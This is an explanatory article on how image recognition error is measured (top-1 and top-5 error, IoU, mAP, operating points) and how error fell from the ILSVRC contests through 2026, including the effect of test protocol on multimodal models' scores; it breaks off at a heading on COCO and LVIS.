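# Error rates of leading image recognition systems since ILSVRC, and when the remaining error is acceptable in use

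## What ILSVRC tested and how an error is counted

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly competition in recognizing objects in photographs, held from 2010 to 2017. University researchers organized it, and every team worked with the same images under the same scoring rules. ImageNet (2010), the project behind the contest, stated in the first year's rules that the aim was to estimate what photographs contain "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", which means searching and tagging pictures. ILSVRC followed the model of an older contest, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 kinds of object and about 20,000 images, but it started with 1,000 kinds and almost 1.5 million images.

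The number of entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The winning classification error fell from about 28% to 2.25% by the final year. The organizers then handed the tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, accuracy on the competition's images was still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

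### Where the images and labels came from

ILSVRC used part of ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, started from WordNet, a database that groups English words into a hierarchy of concepts, so that "husky" sits under "working dog" and that under "dog". They searched for each concept on several image search engines, adding variants ("whippet dog" for "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that they first planned to use students, but the checking would have taken one person about 19 years. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

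Each worker saw a definition and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained what the definition described. Several workers voted on each picture, and hard concepts needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. An independent group checked a sample and found 99.7% of the pictures correctly labelled. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' own account, reports the same accuracy for ILSVRC, with 5 errors in 1,500 test images, though later relabelling found far more errors.

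The workers were asked only whether the named object was somewhere in the picture, not what else was there. Each photograph's single label therefore tends to reflect the search used to find the photograph, as Volkov and colleagues point out, and often names something other than the most prominent object.

The organizers chose 1,000 concepts, or classes, for the contest, none of which contains another. They changed the list in the early years and kept it the same from 2012 on. The final list includes 120 dog breeds. Researchers call this set ImageNet-1k.

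### The four tasks

Classification required systems only to name objects. Localization, which began as a trial in 2011, used the same photographs but also required a box around one example of the named object. Detection, added in 2013, required a box around every object of every target class. Video detection, added in 2015, required the same in each frame of a clip, which is harder because of motion blur, sudden changes of size and objects passing behind one another.

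| Task | Classes | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1,000 | 1,281,167 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
| Localization | 1,000 | same images, 523,966 with boxes | same images, all with boxes | same images, all with boxes |
| Detection | 200 | 456,567 images | 20,121 images | 40,152 images |
| Detection in video | 30 | 4,000 clips | 1,314 clips | 2,000 clips |

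The still-image figures come from Russakovsky and colleagues and from ImageNet's download page (2015). They apply from 2012 onward for the first two tasks and from 2014 onward for detection, though the organizers partly refreshed the detection test images in later years. The video figures are for 2017. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) gives the training and validation counts, and subtracting these from the 7,314 clips that Park and colleagues report gives the test count. The set had grown from 5,354 clips in 2015, based on the numbers in *Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection* (Han, Khorrami and colleagues, 2016).

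Teams trained their systems on the training set and tuned them on the validation set, whose labels they could see. The organizers kept the test labels private, except those for 2010, and scored entries on their own server. Researchers today generally report ImageNet-1k results on the 50,000 validation images, so recent figures and winning contest scores were measured on different images.

Classification stopped being a separate task in 2015. Teams had to submit class labels together with bounding boxes, but those interested only in classification could give the whole image as the box (ImageNet, 2015). The organizers kept publishing a classification error until the challenge ended.

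### Top-1 and top-5 error

Russakovsky and colleagues describe a photograph of a strawberry and an apple that is labeled "strawberry". Suppose a system's five best guesses, starting with the most confident, are apple, strawberry, fig, lemon and pomegranate. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the system's best guess does not match the label, so this image counts as an error. Top-5 error is the share for which none of the five best guesses matches. The second guess matches here, so the image counts as correct under top-5.

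Top-1 and top-5 error can differ widely on the same test set. Suppose that in ten images, the first guess matches the label for seven, one of the other four guesses matches for two, and no guess matches for the last. Top-1 error is then 30% and top-5 error is 10%. Top-5 error can never exceed top-1 error. The extra guesses help very little if a system picks at random from 1,000 classes, which gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%.

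The organizers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label. Listing every object would have meant answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of 150,000 validation and test images, which was far too expensive. Without a full list, if a system reported an apple in a photograph labelled as something else, the organizers could not tell whether an apple was there. With five guesses, a system could name several objects without penalty as long as one matched the label.

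However, top-5 error allows five guesses even when a photograph shows only one object. If a system shown a single husky guesses malamute first and husky third, it has misidentified the dog, but top-5 error doesn't count this mistake. Top-1 error has the opposite fault, since it counts some correct answers, such as the apple, as mistakes. Top-1 error is the closer measure for a use that acts on one answer, but neither counts mistakes exactly.

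In the first years the organizers also computed a hierarchical error, which penalized a mistake more the further apart the two classes lay in WordNet. Mistaking a dog for a container ship drew a much larger penalty than mistaking one breed of dog for another. The organizers dropped this measure, along with top-1, from 2012 because all three measures ranked the teams in the same order. That is a good reason in a contest, but a weaker one for somebody deciding whether to rely on a system, who needs to know how bad the mistakes are as well as which system makes the fewest.

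### Localization error and overlapping boxes

The organizers scored each predicted box by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A box passes if its IoU is more than 0.5. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. They share 70 × 100 = 7,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,000 = 13,000, so the IoU is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54, and the box passes. At 40 pixels the IoU drops to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43, and the box fails. A box that is 20 pixels off both sideways and downwards also fails, with an IoU of 0.47.

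Localization error is the share of images for which no guess has both the right class and a box that overlaps the object enough. ImageNet (2011) specifies that a correct class with a poor box counts as a full error, the same as a wrong class. A given set of guesses can therefore never have a lower localization error than top-5 error. If an image contains several examples of the labelled object, a box around any of them is enough. The organizers also excluded 3.5% of the images, such as those of bunches of bananas, because no one could tell where one object ended and the next began.

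### Average precision for detection

A detector can return any number of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so there is no fixed number of answers to mark. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator sets a score threshold and keeps only the boxes above it. A kept box is a true positive if it overlaps a real object of its class enough, and otherwise a false positive. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the area under that curve.

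Suppose the test images contain four dogs and a detector returns six boxes for the class "dog":

| Rank | Score | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | second box on the first dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | a cat | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
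| 6 | 0.40 | box too large | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by 0.25 at each of ranks 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each increase by the precision at that rank and adding the results gives 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth dog adds nothing because the detector never found it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all the classes, 200 in the detection task and 30 in video.

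The detector missed 25% of the dogs, and 50% of its boxes were wrong, so its average precision of 0.69 does not correspond to a 31% error rate. Average precision also depends on the order of the boxes, which can hide mistakes. Removing the wrong boxes at ranks 5 and 6 would leave it at 0.69, but anyone acting on every box would have two fewer wrong ones to deal with.

The organizers lowered the required overlap for objects smaller than roughly 25 by 25 pixels, which make up 5.5% of objects in the detection validation set. For objects this small, an error of a few pixels can greatly reduce the IoU. A 20 by 20 pixel box around a 10 by 10 pixel object has an IoU of only 0.25, although it is off by about 5 pixels on each side, which is no worse than the error human annotators make.

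### False positives, false negatives and the operating point

Many systems in daily use answer a yes-or-no question, and then there are two ways to be wrong. Imagine a camera in a bottling plant that looks for cracked bottles, and a trial on 1,000 bottles of which 100 have cracks:

| | System flags the bottle | System passes the bottle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 30 | 870 | 900 |

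The system misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 bottles, 20 cracked and 30 sound, an error rate of 5%. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases missed, here 20 of 100 cracked bottles, or 20%. One cracked bottle in five therefore reaches the customer, even though the overall error rate is 5%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases correctly flagged, 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, here 30 of 900 sound bottles, or 3.3%. Specificity is the share of negative cases correctly passed, 96.7%.

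Like a detector, the camera system produces a score for each bottle, and somebody has to choose the score above which it raises the flag. That choice is the operating point. Moving it trades one kind of mistake for the other, and the overall error rate may not register the change at all:

| Threshold | Cracked bottles missed | Sound bottles flagged | Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
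| High | 50 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 5% | 80% | 96.7% |
| Low | 2 | 48 | 5% | 98% | 94.7% |

With the high threshold, the plant discards no good bottles but ships half of the cracked ones. With the low threshold, it ships two cracked bottles. A device that passed every bottle would have an error rate of 10% and detect no cracked ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points at once by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate. Deng and colleagues plotted these curves in 2009 for classes such as elk and killer whale.

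With 1,000 classes, a single error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among them. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images for each class, so a 5% error rate means 2,500 wrong answers out of 50,000. There could be two or three errors in each class, or the system could get every image wrong in 50 classes and none wrong in the other 950. In the second case, the system would fail every time for someone who needed it to recognize one of those 50 classes.

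## How classification error fell from 2010 to 2026

The winning top-5 error in ILSVRC fell every year and ended at less than a tenth of its starting value. The table lists winners that trained only on the images the organizers provided. Russakovsky and colleagues give the figures up to 2014, and the rest come from the official results in ImageNet (2015), ImageNet (2016) and ImageNet (2017).

| Year | Winning team | Main method | Top-5 error | Change from previous year |
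|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, University of Illinois and Rutgers | hand-designed features | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed features | 25.8% | −9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | AlexNet, a convolutional neural network | 16.4% | −36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% | −29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 22-layer network | 6.7% | −43% |
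| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research Asia) | 152-layer network with residual connections | 3.57% | −46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security) | ensemble of several network types | 2.99% | −16% |
| 2017 | WMW (Momenta and University of Oxford) | squeeze-and-excitation networks | 2.25% | −25% |

The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.251% in 2017, an average cut of about 30% a year ((2.251 / 28.2)^(1/7) = 0.70). At that pace error halves roughly every two years. The organizers changed 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and 90 in 2012, so the first two yearly cuts compare results on slightly different tests. From 2012 to 2017, when the test stayed the same, the average cut was 33% a year. The 2012 winner made 9.4 fewer errors per 100 images than the previous winner, while the 2017 winner made only 0.7 fewer.

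Most of the fall in error during the contest years came from better networks rather than more training images. Accounts of the 2012 contest often give SuperVision's error as 15.3% instead of 16.4%, but the lower figure is for networks that also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set. Clarifai cut its error from 11.7% to 11.2% with outside data in 2013. The organizers opened separate tracks for such entries in 2014, but the best of them that year had an error of 11.4%, far behind GoogLeNet. In 2017 a team from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360 added a 5,000-class set of ImageNet pictures and about 33,000 images of its own, and its error fell only from 2.74% to 2.71%.

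### What the main methods changed

In 2010 and 2011, programmers decided what a system should measure in an image. A popular measurement called SIFT records the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch. Another, LBP, records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. The winning systems condensed thousands of these measurements into one long list of numbers per photograph, and a simple classifier then learned how much weight to give each number for each class. Only the weights came from the labelled images, so the classifier could not use a difference between two dog breeds that the measurements had missed.

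SuperVision, a team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, replaced the hand-designed measurements with a convolutional neural network now called AlexNet. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern occurs. The next layer applies new filters to those values, so later layers respond to combinations of patterns, such as an eye or a wheel. Training starts from random filters and adjusts all of them, 60 million numbers in AlexNet's case, to reduce the error on labelled images. Graphics processors made this fast enough to be practical. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, made it harder for the network to memorize individual pictures.

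The runner-up in 2012, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, still used the older approach. It combined SIFT, LBP and several other hand-designed features, according to its abstract in ImageNet (2012), and its error of 26.2% was no better than the winning score of the year before. Most teams then switched to convolutional networks, and in 2013 nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's 16.4%. Clarifai won by averaging the predictions of several large networks. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, had refined their design by visualizing the patterns that each layer responded to.

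The 2014 entries were much deeper than AlexNet, which had eight layers of adjustable filters and weights. The runner-up, VGG from the University of Oxford, had up to 19, and GoogLeNet had 22. Every layer adds computation, but *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) describes how Google's team made the network deeper and wider while holding the total amount of computation constant. Each block of GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes side by side, and intermediate layers that need little computation first shrink the data that the larger filters process.

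Adding still more layers to an ordinary network eventually made it worse, even on its own training images, because training could no longer find good settings. In *Deep Residual Learning*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft solved this with residual connections. An ordinary block of layers turns its input x into an output F(x), while a residual block outputs F(x) + x. The block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, and if no correction helps, F(x) can shrink to zero and the input passes through unchanged. This let the team train networks of 152 layers. Their error of 3.57% was also below the 5.1% that the organizers estimated for a trained person.

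The 2016 winner introduced no comparable new design. The team's abstract, which the blogger umbum reproduces in *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법*, lists four existing kinds of network whose results the team combined into an ensemble. Networks that differ in design or training make partly different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of them. In two other 2016 entries, ensembles made about 12% fewer errors than a single network. SamExynos had an error of 3.61% with one network and 3.17% with three, and NEU_SMILELAB had 4.51% with one and 3.98% with five.

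Most of the later winning scores came from ensembles of several networks. Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one. A phone or camera with room for only one network will probably make more errors than the winning ensemble, even on the same photographs.

WMW's squeeze-and-excitation networks added a small correction step to existing designs. Each filter in a layer produces a map of where a pattern occurs. The "squeeze" step averages each map into a single number. The "excitation" step passes these numbers through a small network that assigns each map a weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the map by its weight. The rest of the photograph can therefore affect how much a pattern in one corner counts.

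### Which gaps between teams exceed sampling error

An error rate measured on 100,000 test images would differ slightly on another 100,000 images of the same kind. For an error rate p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). The 2017 winner had an error rate of 2.25%, so its standard error is √(0.0225 × 0.9775 / 100,000) = 0.00047, or about 0.05 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the measured rate would fall within 0.09 points of the true rate.

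The difference between two teams is less certain, because both scores vary. Squaring the two standard errors, adding them, taking the root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the gap that a pair of equally good systems would exceed only 5% of the time:

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Gap in points | Gap needed to exceed sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | SuperVision, 16.42% | ISI, 26.17% | 9.75 | 0.36 |
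| 2013 | Clarifai, 11.74% | NUS, 12.95% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 6.66% | VGG, 7.32% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | MSRA, 3.567% | ReCeption, 3.581% | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, 2.991% | ResNeXt, 3.031% | 0.040 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | WMW, 2.251% | Trimps-Soushen, 2.481% | 0.230 | 0.13 |

The winners of 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017 were clearly ahead. Russakovsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the first three of those years using a different method. They resampled the test images with replacement at least 20,000 times and recalculated each team's error on every sample. In 99.9% of the samples, GoogLeNet's error was between 6.40% and 6.92%, and VGG's was between 7.05% and 7.60%.

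In 2015 and 2016 the top two teams were effectively tied. The calculation above treats their errors as independent, which somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both teams classified the same images and both are likely to get a hard one wrong. Only images that one system got right and the other got wrong affect the difference in their error counts. In 2015 MSRA made 14 fewer errors than ReCeption. That lead would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 50 such images, which seems low given that each system made more than 3,500 errors. For the 40-image lead in 2016, the limit is about 420 images, which also seems low for two systems with about 3,000 errors each.

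Teams could also submit several entries, and the best one counted. ResNeXt's five entries in 2016 ranged from 3.03% to 3.20%, a spread four times as large as the gap between ResNeXt and the winner. Picking the best of several similar entries on the same test images favours luck as well as skill. To limit this, ImageNet still asks users of its evaluation server to make no more than two submissions a week.

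Every yearly improvement in the winning score was larger than sampling error, so sampling error does not affect the long-run trend. But a difference of a few hundredths of a point is a poor reason to choose one system over another.

### Top-1 error since 2017

By the end of the contest, the best systems failed the top-5 test on one photograph in 44, which made new systems hard to tell apart. Researchers turned to top-1 error, which had started much higher. The AlexNet version with a top-5 error of 16.4% had a top-1 error of about 38%.

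In 2026, Volkov and colleagues tested ten systems against the original labels. The table gives results for eight of them on the 48,114 validation images that show at least one object from the 1,000 classes.

| System | How it chooses a class | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | classifier trained on ImageNet-1k | 8.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | classifier trained on ImageNet-1k | 10.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | classifier trained on ImageNet-1k | 12.9% |
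| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | finds the class name that best matches the image | 13.3% |
| DINOv3 | finds the most similar labelled training images | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | answers freely in words | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | answers freely in words | 29.1% |
| Gemma 4 | answers freely in words | 30.5% |

EVA-02 had the best ImageNet-1k score on the leaderboard of timm, a widely used library of image models, with an accuracy of about 91%. The leaderboard covers only models in that library, so a company could have a better unreleased model. On all 50,000 images, EVA-02's error is 9.3%. These figures slightly understate the error, because Volkov and colleagues accept either name when two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

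Progress on this measure has slowed. EVA-02, published in a journal in September 2024, still led the leaderboard in 2026, whereas no winning ILSVRC score had lasted more than a year. Faulty labels are one reason, because a correct answer gets no credit when the label is wrong.

The choice of measure also affects which systems have an error of five to ten percent. Only the 2014 winner falls within that range under top-5, and later winners did better, but the best classifier of 2026 is still within it under top-1. Reported error rates of about 2% and about 9% may therefore both be correct for ImageNet-1k.

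### How the test protocol changes the score of a multimodal model

GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that accept both pictures and text and reply in text. GPT-5.4's accuracy of about 73% is 19 points below EVA-02's, but the two results are not fully comparable. EVA-02 learned from more than a million labelled examples which kinds of photograph carry which label, and it can choose only among the 1,000 classes. GPT-5.4 answered without those examples or a list of the classes.

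*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter by comparing three ways of asking. It used 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals that only an expert can tell apart.

In an open answer, the model describes what is in the picture in its own words. A second program then converts the answer and all the class names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the class whose numbers are closest to the answer's. A reasonable answer can still fail. For one photograph labelled "breakwater", OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not among the 1,000 classes.

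When the prompt includes the full class list, the model has to pick one of the 1,000 names. GPT-4o still gave an answer that was not on the list for 5.3% of images, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8%. An evaluator can count these answers as wrong or match them to the closest name on the list.

In the multiple-choice test, the model picks from four class names, one of them correct. The other three can be random or easy to confuse with the right one. Kisel and colleagues chose the harder options from the classes that EVA-02 tends to mix up. They ran this test on 625 images, one per class.

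| What GPT-4o had to do | Images | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 31,250 | 29.1% |
| Choose from 1,000 names, other answers count as wrong | 31,250 | 24.6% |
| Choose from 1,000 names, other answers matched to the closest name | 31,250 | 23.6% |
| Choose from 1,000 names, other answers count as wrong | 625 | 25.3% |
| Choose from four names, wrong options similar | 625 | 9.3% |
| Choose from four names, wrong options random | 625 | 0.4% |

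On the same 625 images, the same model's error was 25.3%, 9.3% or 0.4%, depending only on the options it had to choose from. Sampling error is at most about 3.4 points either way, too small to explain the differences. With random options, a photograph of a husky might come with the choices husky, teapot, school bus and volcano, so a model can answer correctly without being able to tell dog breeds apart.

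This sensitivity helps explain why some earlier studies found multimodal models far behind other image systems and others found them about equal. Kisel and colleagues attribute the poor results to evaluators who discarded answers outside the list of class names or matched open answers to those names by simple text search. They attribute the good results to the use of multiple-choice questions.

No single correction converts one kind of score into another. The full list lowered GPT-4o's error by 5.5 points compared with an open answer, after the evaluators matched stray answers to the list. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's error by 9.3 points and Qwen3-VL's by 2. If GPT-5.4 gained as much from the list as GPT-4o did, its error would be about 22%, still two and a half times that of EVA-02. Corrected labels narrow the gap by about five more points, so a real difference remains on this task, but it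 is smaller than the headline scores suggest.

The most useful test protocol for a buyer is the one closest to the intended use. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar object and asks what it is needs a system that answers well without a list of options. A machine that sorts parts into four known bins only has to choose among those four, and its error rate will depend largely on how similar the parts look.

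### Where error fell below 1%

On some tests, error fell below 1% years ago. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google reported that a network called the Vision Transformer had an error of 0.5% on the set's 10,000 test images, or about 50 mistakes. They had first trained it on about 300 million other images.

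The same type of network, with the same preparation, had an error of 5.5% on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, and a top-1 error of 11.5% on ImageNet-1k. These errors were higher than the 0.5% on CIFAR-10 because the tasks were harder. The ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 leave few chances for confusion, while ImageNet-1k includes 120 dog breeds and its pictures often show several objects. A low error rate on one set of classes is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on another, even for the same model.

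The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is closer to a practical application. It contains photographs of real signs in 43 classes, taken from a moving car. In the 2011 contest, a year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA won with a group of convolutional networks that misclassified 68 of the 12,630 test images, an error of 0.54%. Their training method was similar to AlexNet's, but the task was much easier. Designers make traffic signs easy to tell apart, and every sign of one type has the same shape and colours. The benchmark's images are also cropped around a single sign, whereas a system in a car must first find the sign in the scene.

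## Why localization, detection and video errors stayed higher

Throughout ILSVRC, systems were better at naming an object than at finding it. The table shows the results the organizers used to chart progress in each task, alongside the winning top-5 classification error. The localization errors up to 2013 and the tracking scores come from Park and colleagues, and the first detection score comes from ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013). The rest come from the official results in ImageNet (2014), ImageNet (2015), ImageNet (2016) and ImageNet (2017).

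| Year | Classification error | Localization error | Detection mAP | Video mAP | Video mAP with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 43% | | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 34% | | | |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 30% | 0.23 | | |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.44 | | |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 0.62 | 0.68 | |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.545 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.641 |

Localization error fell by about 85% between 2011 and 2017, and classification error by 91%. In the final year, the best localization entry still made nearly three times as many errors as the best classification entry. The last three columns show mAP, so higher is better. Video scores are higher than still-image scores, but the video task had only 30 classes, while the still-image task had 200.

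The 2014 detection winner, GoogLeNet, also trained on the classification images, which the organizers treated as outside data that year. The best entry that didn't use these images scored only 0.37. The table leaves out a few higher scores from the track for entries with additional training data, such as 0.73 in the 2015 video task and 0.643 in the 2017 tracking task.

### Naming an object and boxing it

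WMW had the lowest classification error in 2017 but submitted no boxes, and its official localization error was 59.1%. The rules allowed a whole-image box, which passes whenever the object fills more than half of the picture. This would explain why 41% of the images still counted as correct.

A correct name with a badly placed box counts as a localization error but not as a classification error. Subtracting an entry's classification error from its localization error therefore gives the share of images in which the system named the object correctly but placed the box badly. The result is approximate because the organizers left 3.5% of the images out of the localization score.

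| Year | Entry | Classification error | Localization error | Named but not boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | VGG (localization winner) | 7.41% | 25.32% | 17.9% |
| 2015 | MSRA (localization winner) | 3.57% | 9.02% | 5.5% |
| 2015 | ReCeption | 3.58% | 19.58% | 16.0% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (localization winner) | 2.99% | 7.71% | 4.7% |
| 2017 | NUS-Qihoo, tuned for boxes (localization winner) | 3.41% | 6.23% | 2.8% |
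| 2017 | NUS-Qihoo, tuned for names | 2.74% | 8.81% | 6.1% |
| 2017 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.48% | 6.50% | 4.0% |

A low classification error does not guarantee accurate bounding boxes. MSRA and ReCeption were effectively tied at classification in 2015, but ReCeption made more than twice as many localization errors. In 2017 NUS-Qihoo submitted separate entries for the two tasks. The entry tuned for localization made more classification errors than the other entry but less than half as many localization errors. The two skills are compatible, since Trimps-Soushen came second in both tasks that year.

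Most of the progress in localization after 2014 came from more accurate bounding boxes. The winning system's error rate fell by 19 percentage points between 2014 and 2017, and about 15 of those points came from images in which the earlier system had named the object correctly but not boxed it correctly.

A system that is good at locating one object isn't necessarily good at finding every object in an image. NUS-Qihoo had the lowest localization error in 2017 but a detection mAP of only 0.66. BDAT, a team from Nanjing University of Information Science & Technology and Imperial College London, won the detection task with 0.73, although its best localization error was 8.1%.

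### What makes detection harder

In the localization task, every photograph contains at least one object from the 1,000 classes, and a system gets five tries at drawing a box around one example. A detection system must determine how many objects there are, if any. The organizers penalized both missed objects and duplicate detections, according to *Great ImageNet Detection Results* (2015), a University of Adelaide post about its own entry.

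Duplicates are common because a detector examines many overlapping regions, and several of them may contain the same dog. Most detectors therefore finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily. Deleting too few boxes leaves duplicates, while deleting too many can remove the correct box for one of two people standing close together.

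Small objects cause trouble even during training. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid of points, and the training procedure assigns each object to points inside its box. An object smaller than the gap between points may contain none of them, so the network learns nothing from it. The YOLO26 training procedure guarantees such objects at least some points. Partly hidden objects are a different problem, because the detector has to recognize a chair, for example, from the part that sticks out from behind a table.

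A detector must also place its boxes accurately. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested a large detector, DINO-Swin-L, on everyday photographs. When a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.5, the detector found 69.8% of the objects, and 82.5% of its boxes were correct. At a threshold of 0.95, those figures fell to 22.2% and 29.7%. A 100 by 100 pixel box fails at that threshold if it is 3 pixels too far to one side.

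Finally, most of a typical photograph is background, and a detector can raise a false alarm anywhere in it. A detector that examined 2,000 regions in each photograph and correctly rejected 99.9% of the background regions would still draw about two false boxes per photograph.

### Following objects through a video

Motion blur can make an object unrecognizable in one frame even when it is clear in the next, so detectors do better when they use neighbouring frames. In 2015 the UIUC-IFP team raised its video mAP from 0.434 to 0.487 by linking boxes across frames. In 2016 the CUVideo team raised the score of its four-network ensemble from 0.741 to 0.768 by using information from the rest of the clip.

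In the tracking version of the task, the system also had to give each object an identity number and keep it throughout the clip. Boxes that share a number form a tracklet. The organizers counted a tracklet as correct if its overlap with the object's true path met a threshold, and averaged the score over several thresholds. If a system swaps the numbers of two dogs as they cross, the ordinary video score does not change, but both tracklets follow the wrong dog for part of the clip.

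The 2017 winner, a team from Imperial College London and the University of Sydney, submitted entries that scored 0.809 to 0.818 without tracking. With tracking, its entries scored lower and differed more, at 0.545 and 0.641. Someone counting the animals that pass a camera needs the tracking score, because a system that loses an animal and finds it again may count it twice.

### Why an mAP of 0.66 does not mean that 34% of objects are missed

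The 2016 detection winner had an mAP of 0.66. It is tempting to conclude that it missed 34% of the objects, but the score combines misses and false alarms over every possible threshold. Suppose 100 photographs contain 100 bicycles in total, and a detector gives these results:

| Score threshold | Bicycles found | Bicycles missed | False boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
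| 0.7 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Recall rises by 0.20 in each row, so average precision is 0.20 × (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.66. A real calculation takes one step per box. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 40% of the bicycles and draws one false box for every five photographs. At 0.1, it misses none but draws three false boxes per photograph. A detector that found 66 bicycles with no false boxes but missed the other 34 at every threshold would also score 0.66.

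Real detectors show the same mismatch. Jiang and colleagues chose for each detector the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | mAP | Objects missed | Boxes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 38.4 | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| DETR | 41.5 | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| DyHead | 45.9 | 41.9% | 23.4% |
| DINO-Swin-L | 59.6 | 30.2% | 17.5% |

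DyHead has a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN but missed slightly more objects, because it drew far fewer wrong boxes. It would find more objects at a lower confidence threshold. A fair comparison therefore measures both detectors' misses at the same number of false alarms per image.

The photographs in this test contain about seven objects each, so DINO-Swin-L's percentages amount to roughly two missed objects and one false box per photograph. The true number of false boxes is higher, because Jiang and colleagues discarded any box whose class did not appear in the photograph, such as a box labelled "giraffe" in a photograph of an office.

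A buyer should ask for the number of misses and false alarms per image at the threshold the system will use. The buyer should also ask how much overlap was required to count a detection as correct, and for separate figures on the objects that matter most. A car maker, for example, would need figures for distant pedestrians, because an average over 80 classes and all sizes can look good even when the system misses many of them.

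### Results on COCO and LVIS up to 2026

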